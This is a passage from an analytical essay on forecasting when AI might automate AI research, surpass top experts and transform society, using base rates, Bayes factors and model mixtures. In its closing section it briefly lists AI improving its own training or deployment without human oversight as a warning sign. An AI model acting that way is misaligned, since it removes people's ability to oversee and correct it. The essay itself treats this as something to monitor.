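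Fifteen months later, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had only doubled, measured by benchmark scores and against a much later baseline. The acceleration also has to last two years. For that period to end before 2029, it must begin by the start of 2027, which leaves hardly any time for a slow start. If progress were twice as fast as the baseline in January 2027 and rose steadily to four times as fast by the end of 2028, it would average three times the baseline and just qualify.

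That makes a threefold acceleration look more likely than it did in 2025, and the superforecasters' 8% now seems low. The result will still be only weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the acceleration happens, the experts gave it 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did (20% against 8%). If it doesn't, the superforecasters gave that outcome only 1.15 times the probability that the experts did (92% against 80%).

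The two groups might have agreed if they had known more about AI's research abilities. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about what would happen to society. The study covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. They still disagreed when they supposed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean human-level AI, which they expected to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters thought that physical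 limits and human intervention would hinder such changes. These medians are rough because there were only 18 participants, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat a forecast of a TED-AI as a forecast of social transformation.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Kokotajlo has one of the best records of anyone who expects a near-term singularity. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published a description of the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, judges most of it right up to early 2025. It lists two events that Kokotajlo predicted too late. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI victories over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo when he wrote the post, so he wasn't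 a neutral judge, but anyone can check the dates.

The group's later forecasts have moved in both directions.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion, then superintelligence | Mid-2027, then early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034, as The Independent reported |
| April 2026 | AI that could replace a company's software engineers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
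| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | All of the group's forecasters think it likely in 2027 |

The first change was smaller than it looks, because *AI 2027* described the year the group thought most likely, and its members' medians were later. In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, Kokotajlo says that his dates were already beyond 2027 when the scenario came out and had since become "a bit longer still", at around 2030. The milestones in the table also differ, since a company might be able to do without its programmers well before it could do without its researchers.

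Even so, small changes in assumptions can move a forecast a long way. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for its earlier dates. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of how long AI's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the horizon he thought AI would need to replace programmers, from three years of work to one.

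A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. METR's 80% time horizon was about three hours in April. At 2,000 working hours a year, a horizon of three years is about 11 doublings away, which would take about five years at 5.5 months per doubling. A horizon of one year is 9.4 doublings away, which would take a little over three years at four months per doubling. The shorter horizon and the faster doubling both seem reasonable, and together they bring the date forward by almost two years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted in August that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any would. They also began to use revenue and the speed-up of programmers.

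Forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence, but there is a way to check whether they overreact. If a forecaster's probabilities make sense, the squares of all the changes, from a starting probability *p* until the answer is known, should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. A swing from 50% to 75% adds 0.25², or about 0.06, so one or two swings of that size are normal. A forecaster who made one every few months for years would be overreacting to the latest news. The AI Futures Project hasn't published enough comparable probabilities to apply this test properly, but four updates in a year are too few to show that it overreacts.

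Other forecasters have had similar trouble. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought AI might handle eight-hour tasks by August 2025. AI fell short of that, and he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual. METR's report then showed faster progress than he expected. Mowshowitz complains that people who made big changes to their forecasts in November should have made them months earlier, when AI companies were already describing how fast their research was going. He also points out that when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate can move a forecast date a lot.

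The swings are therefore better evidence of how precise these forecasts are than of whether they are biased. Kokotajlo's expected date moved from around 2030 to 2027 between January and November 2026. A change of the same size in the other direction would move it back past the end of 2029.

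## Combining the base rate with the current evidence

Whether Kokotajlo changed his forecast too much depends on how likely he thought an early date was before he saw the new evidence, and on how strong that evidence was. Bayes' rule combines the two into an updated probability.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't. A 1% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and a 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

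odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The *Bayes factor* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the prediction is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the prediction is false. Suppose the evidence is 20 times as likely if a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives by the end of 2029 as if none does. A forecaster who starts at 1% goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or 17%. A forecaster who starts at 5% goes from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 20 to 19, which is a probability of 20/39, or 51%.

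| Starting probability | Factor of 2 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% | 84% |

The two starting points are roughly the base rates for a TED-AI from Davidson's method and from Laplace's rule. If two people agree completely about the evidence but start from different base rates, one will think a TED-AI by 2029 is unlikely and the other will think it is about as likely as not.

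### What could justify a factor of 20

The factor is the probability of seeing METR's report on Anthropic if a TED-AI is coming by 2029, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is. The report fits the first case well, because AI would probably be speeding up AI research by now if a TED-AI were two years away. But if the report had a 10% chance of appearing without a TED-AI by 2029, the factor couldn't be higher than 10, because the numerator can't be higher than 100%. To justify a factor of 20 by itself, METR's finding would need at most a 5% chance of appearing without a TED-AI by 2029.

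That seems too low, because several ordinary explanations could account for the same finding. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, or its researchers may have had many more chips for experiments. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress now requires more research spending. Even if the acceleration is real and due to AI, a TED-AI could still take ten years.

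The finding surprised forecasters, and a surprising measurement is more likely to be wrong than an expected one. Even in their most aggressive forecast, Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance to AI making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from a 4% chance, the probability that the speed-up is real and METR reports it is 0.04 × 0.8, or 3.2%, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.96 × 0.1, or 9.6%. After METR's report, the odds would still be three to one against a real speed-up of that size.

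Several weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. One such piece came in November, when a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that others have since verified the proof independently. The result is astonishing, but because a computer can check a proof, we should expect it both if a TED-AI is close and if AI becomes superb at work that computers can check but stays mediocre at the rest.

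METR has started to test the rest, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, AI models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results like these are more likely if a TED-AI is far off, so their Bayes factor is below 1.

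If METR's report on Anthropic multiplies the odds by 5, the mathematics by 3 and the poor judgement by 0.5, together they multiply the odds by 7.5. That raises a starting probability of 1% to 7%, and one of 5% to 28%. Other people will choose other numbers, but anyone who wants a combined factor of 20 should be able to break it down like this.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying factors is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something that the others don't. Mother Jones identifies METR's report as the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm among AI safety experts. Giving the report a factor of 5 and the experts' alarm another factor of 5 would raise a 1% starting probability to 20%, when the report alone would justify 5%. The experts know a lot about AI, so their alarm is still some evidence, but only to the extent that it reflects what they know beyond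 the report.

Different charts can also provide overlapping evidence. Many forecasts rely on METR's graph of time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index is not fully separate evidence, because Naam notes that among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the time horizon. Todd has used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate the time horizons of models that METR can no longer measure well. A forecaster who cites the graph, the index and Todd's estimates therefore has much less than three independent pieces of evidence.

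Witkin thinks the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, because a computer scores every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves working with others. This goes too far, since AI has also improved at real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 the company's AI agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they completed 46%. But if Witkin is even partly right, the graph's limits weaken every forecast that relies on it.

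The starting probability can already include some of the current evidence. Davidson gets his higher base rates by counting each increase in computing power as another attempt at building human-level AI. Someone who starts from one of these rates and then cites the growth of computing power as a reason to expect human-level AI sooner counts that growth twice.

### The chain of milestones in numbers

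Williams divides the case for a near singularity into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Some people accept one of these and doubt the next, so it helps to estimate them separately. With the milestones used here, and the end of 2029 as the deadline for all three:

P(social transformation) = P(SAR) × P(TED-AI if SAR) × P(social transformation if TED-AI)

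SAR stands for a superhuman AI researcher. The numbers below are invented to represent a rapid view and a slow one.

| Step, by the end of 2029 | Rapid view | Slow view | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A SAR arrives | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| A TED-AI arrives, if a SAR does | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Society is transformed, if a TED-AI arrives | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| All three | 22% | 1% | 19 |

The last step accounts for almost half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, more than either of the other steps. If the slow forecaster accepted the rapid forecaster's figure of 0.4 for that step, the slow forecaster's result would rise from 1.2% to 4.8%. Accepting either of the rapid forecaster's other figures instead would leave it below 3%. If the rapid forecaster accepted 0.1 for the last step, the rapid forecaster's result would fall from 22% to under 6%.

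History is also most useful for the last step. The slow spread of electric motors, beliefs and laws shows very little about whether a company can build a SAR. Neither history nor METR's report is very useful for the middle step.

A figure of 0.4 for the last step is hard to defend. Alexander's estimates gave about a 17% chance that AI would do half of knowledge work within two years of being able to do most of it. The 0.4 figure is more than double that, even though social transformation requires much more than AI doing half of knowledge work. A forecaster who picks 0.4 has to believe that a TED-AI would remove most of the delays caused by disagreements between people.

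The chain also shows that even strong evidence about AI research may add only a little to the probability of social transformation. Suppose the slow forecaster sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if a SAR is coming by 2029 as if one isn't. Their probability of a SAR rises from 40% to 93%, but their probability of social transformation rises only from 1.2% to 2.8%.

Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. A SAR in 2027 would mean that AI research had turned out to be easier than many people thought, which would make a TED-AI more likely than it is in general. Karnofsky uses conditional probabilities in his argument that this century may be the most important ever. He gives about a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century, at least a 50% chance that humans would then soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever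 replaced them could build a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation. These multiply to at least 17%. People who forget to assume the earlier steps tend to choose numbers that are too low, and the error grows with each added step. For example, ten steps that each seem 80% likely multiply to 11%.

### Mixing models by weight

Forecasters also disagree about which model of AI progress to use. In one, better software keeps speeding up research until a TED-AI arrives, while in another, a shortage of chips for experiments ends the speedup early. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding. He says it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and he doesn't think anyone else knows which will happen either.

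Someone in that position shouldn't pick the more plausible model and ignore the other. A better method is to give each model a weight, *w*, equal to the probability that it is right, and then average their forecasts:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂

For example, suppose a fast model gives a 50% chance of a TED-AI by the end of 2029 and a slow model gives 1%. A forecaster who thinks the slow model is 80% likely to be right gets 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or 10.8%. Using only the slow model, which the forecaster thinks is probably right, would give 1%.

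More than nine-tenths of the 10.8% comes from the fast model, despite its small weight, because the slow model gives almost no chance of a TED-AI so soon. Disagreement about the 2029 estimate is therefore mostly about how much weight the fast model deserves, since doubling that weight roughly doubles the estimate. The slow model contributes more over longer periods. If the fast model gave 95% by 2060 and the slow one 30%, the average would be 43%, and more than half of that would come from the slow model.

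Forecasters should therefore be careful about how much weight they give a model. Anyone can invent a model in which a TED-AI is certain by 2028, and giving it 5% because nobody can disprove it would add five percentage points to the forecast. A model should get more weight when it predicts things that other models didn't. If the fast model had made METR's finding four times as likely as the slow model did, its weight would rise from 20% to 50%, and the average from 10.8% to 25.5%. This is Bayes' rule again, so a forecaster who changes the weights because of METR's report shouldn't also multiply the result by a factor for that report.

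A good mixture also needs at least one model that could be right if Anthropic's numbers are wrong. Most of the methods in Lifland and colleagues' November update depend on those numbers.

### Common errors

Base rates for social transformation run from 0.07% to 3%, so people can choose a reference class that gives the answer they want. Karnofsky describes a more extreme case, in which civilisation will last for billions of years. The chance that any given century is the most important one is then less than 1 in 10 million, and a Bayes factor of 20 would raise that only to about 1 in 500,000. He replies that the same assumption would put us among the very earliest humans, which makes our century more likely to matter. Forecasters have probably chosen a class for the answer it gives if they use only one and can't say why the others are worse, or if they use a count of economic revolutions to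 argue against a SAR.

A related mistake is to treat "nothing ever happens" as evidence. The saying fairly summarizes why base rates for dramatic events are low, but someone who starts at 1% for that reason and then dismisses METR's report because it predicts a dramatic event has counted the rarity twice. Alexander admits that the saying contributes to the probability he gives to AI arriving after 2045, and calls this a "naive overapplication". The saying has been a poor guide to AI's abilities. Williams notes that in 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025.

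Tadepalli also accuses people who expect a singularity soon of making "suspiciously asymmetric" updates. Updating in only one direction does violate Bayes' rule. A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose a forecaster at 20% thought there was a 30% chance that METR would find a large acceleration, and would raise the estimate to 40% if it did. The forecaster should also have been ready to lower it to about 11% if METR didn't, because 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 11.4 ≈ 20.

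The charge is unfair to some of the best-known forecasters. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and Greenblatt had lowered his expectations that August. There were also good reasons for some changes towards earlier dates. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January 2026 she guessed the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours, up from five. But the charge probably fits many who were shocked by METR's report and barely noticed Google DeepMind catching up with Anthropic.

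Many of the shortest forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but people often quote them without this condition. Suppose the chance of a TED-AI by the end of 2029 is 56% without a slowdown, as on the rapid view above, and 15% with one. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 0.7 × 56% + 0.3 × 15%, or 44%. Kokotajlo's group wants the United States and China to pause the most advanced research for a couple of years, which would use up most of the time before 2030. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale, and a treaty does seem unlikely soon. Smaller steps look more likely. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed a shared measure for pacing AI progress. Stronger evidence that a SAR is close would also make governments more willing to act, so some of the evidence that should raise the 56%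 should also raise the 30%.

Finally, people compare forecasts of different events. Mowshowitz lists six things that "timelines" can refer to, including the arrival of an AI with certain abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Quoting Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation without his 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 makes his view seem much further from Kokotajlo's than it is.

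### What to watch before 2029

Makrehchi, a computer engineer, has published five tests for telling a singularity from ordinary progress. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, asks whether:

- simple trends still predict what AI can do;
- AI improves its own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight;
- audits and incident reports still reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight;
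- computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
- job markets, schools and law adapt over years, or change overwhelms them within months.

By most of these, progress in late 2026 still looks ordinary. People direct the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and chips are scarce. Makrehchi also argues that no past change was a true singularity, because societies eventually learned to govern even printing and nuclear weapons.

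The tests have two weaknesses. First, a trend can fail because progress stops, which would be evidence against a singularity, so the direction of the failure matters. Second, an intelligence explosion may be well under way by the time AI improves itself without any human oversight, so a forecaster also needs earlier signs. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Observation before 2029 | Milestone | Estimate should go |
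|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents complete over 80% of research tasks that take people four to eight hours (35% in October 2026) | SAR | Up |
| Success on those tasks levels off near 50% | SAR | Down |
| Anthropic's faster progress continues without faster growth in chips for experiments | SAR | Up |
| Companies with weaker AI assistants keep catching up with the leaders | SAR | Down |
| METR's staff find most AI-designed tests useful (none in November 2026) | SAR and TED-AI | Up |
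| AI matches top experts in a field with slow feedback, such as designing clinical trials | TED-AI | Up |
| AI keeps solving famous mathematical problems but improves little at work that computers can't check | TED-AI | Down |
| New firms built around AI take over half of a large, regulated market | Social transformation | Up |
| AI companies' combined revenue grows by less than half in a year | Social transformation | Down |
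| The United States and China agree to pause advanced AI research | All three | Down |

OpenAI's figures are among the most useful because they describe real work and the company has published them more than once. Agents' success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. At that pace, it would pass 80% around the end of 2027. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

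A stricter measure, which requires AI to succeed 80% of the time, gives a later date. Naam calculates that AI meets this standard only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Getting from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes about five doublings. AI would get there in mid-2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in early 2030 if each takes eight, so the doubling time over the next year will help narrow the range.

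It helps to set a test in advance, as Todd did in the spring of 2026. He estimated that Claude Mythos should complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time, which would have been six months of progress in two months. By Naam's figures, the preview version managed about four hours. That was mild evidence against a sudden acceleration, though measurements on tasks this long are rough.

Some dated predictions can also be checked soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes how Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. If that doesn't happen, companies' own forecasts should count for less. In his debate with Kokotajlo, which Patel hosted, Erdil predicted that by next year AI would beat any video game on the large online store Steam and fold laundry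 with robots at roughly human speed. Success at these tasks would be impressive but should barely raise the estimate, because Erdil predicted it even though he doesn't expect full automation until 2040.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so if it doesn't arrive that year, that would count against his view. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a fast model with a 60% chance of a TED-AI in 2027 and a slow model with a 5% chance. The chance of the year ending without one is 40% under the fast model and 95% under the slow model. If that happens, the forecaster should lower the weight on the fast model from 50% to about 30%.
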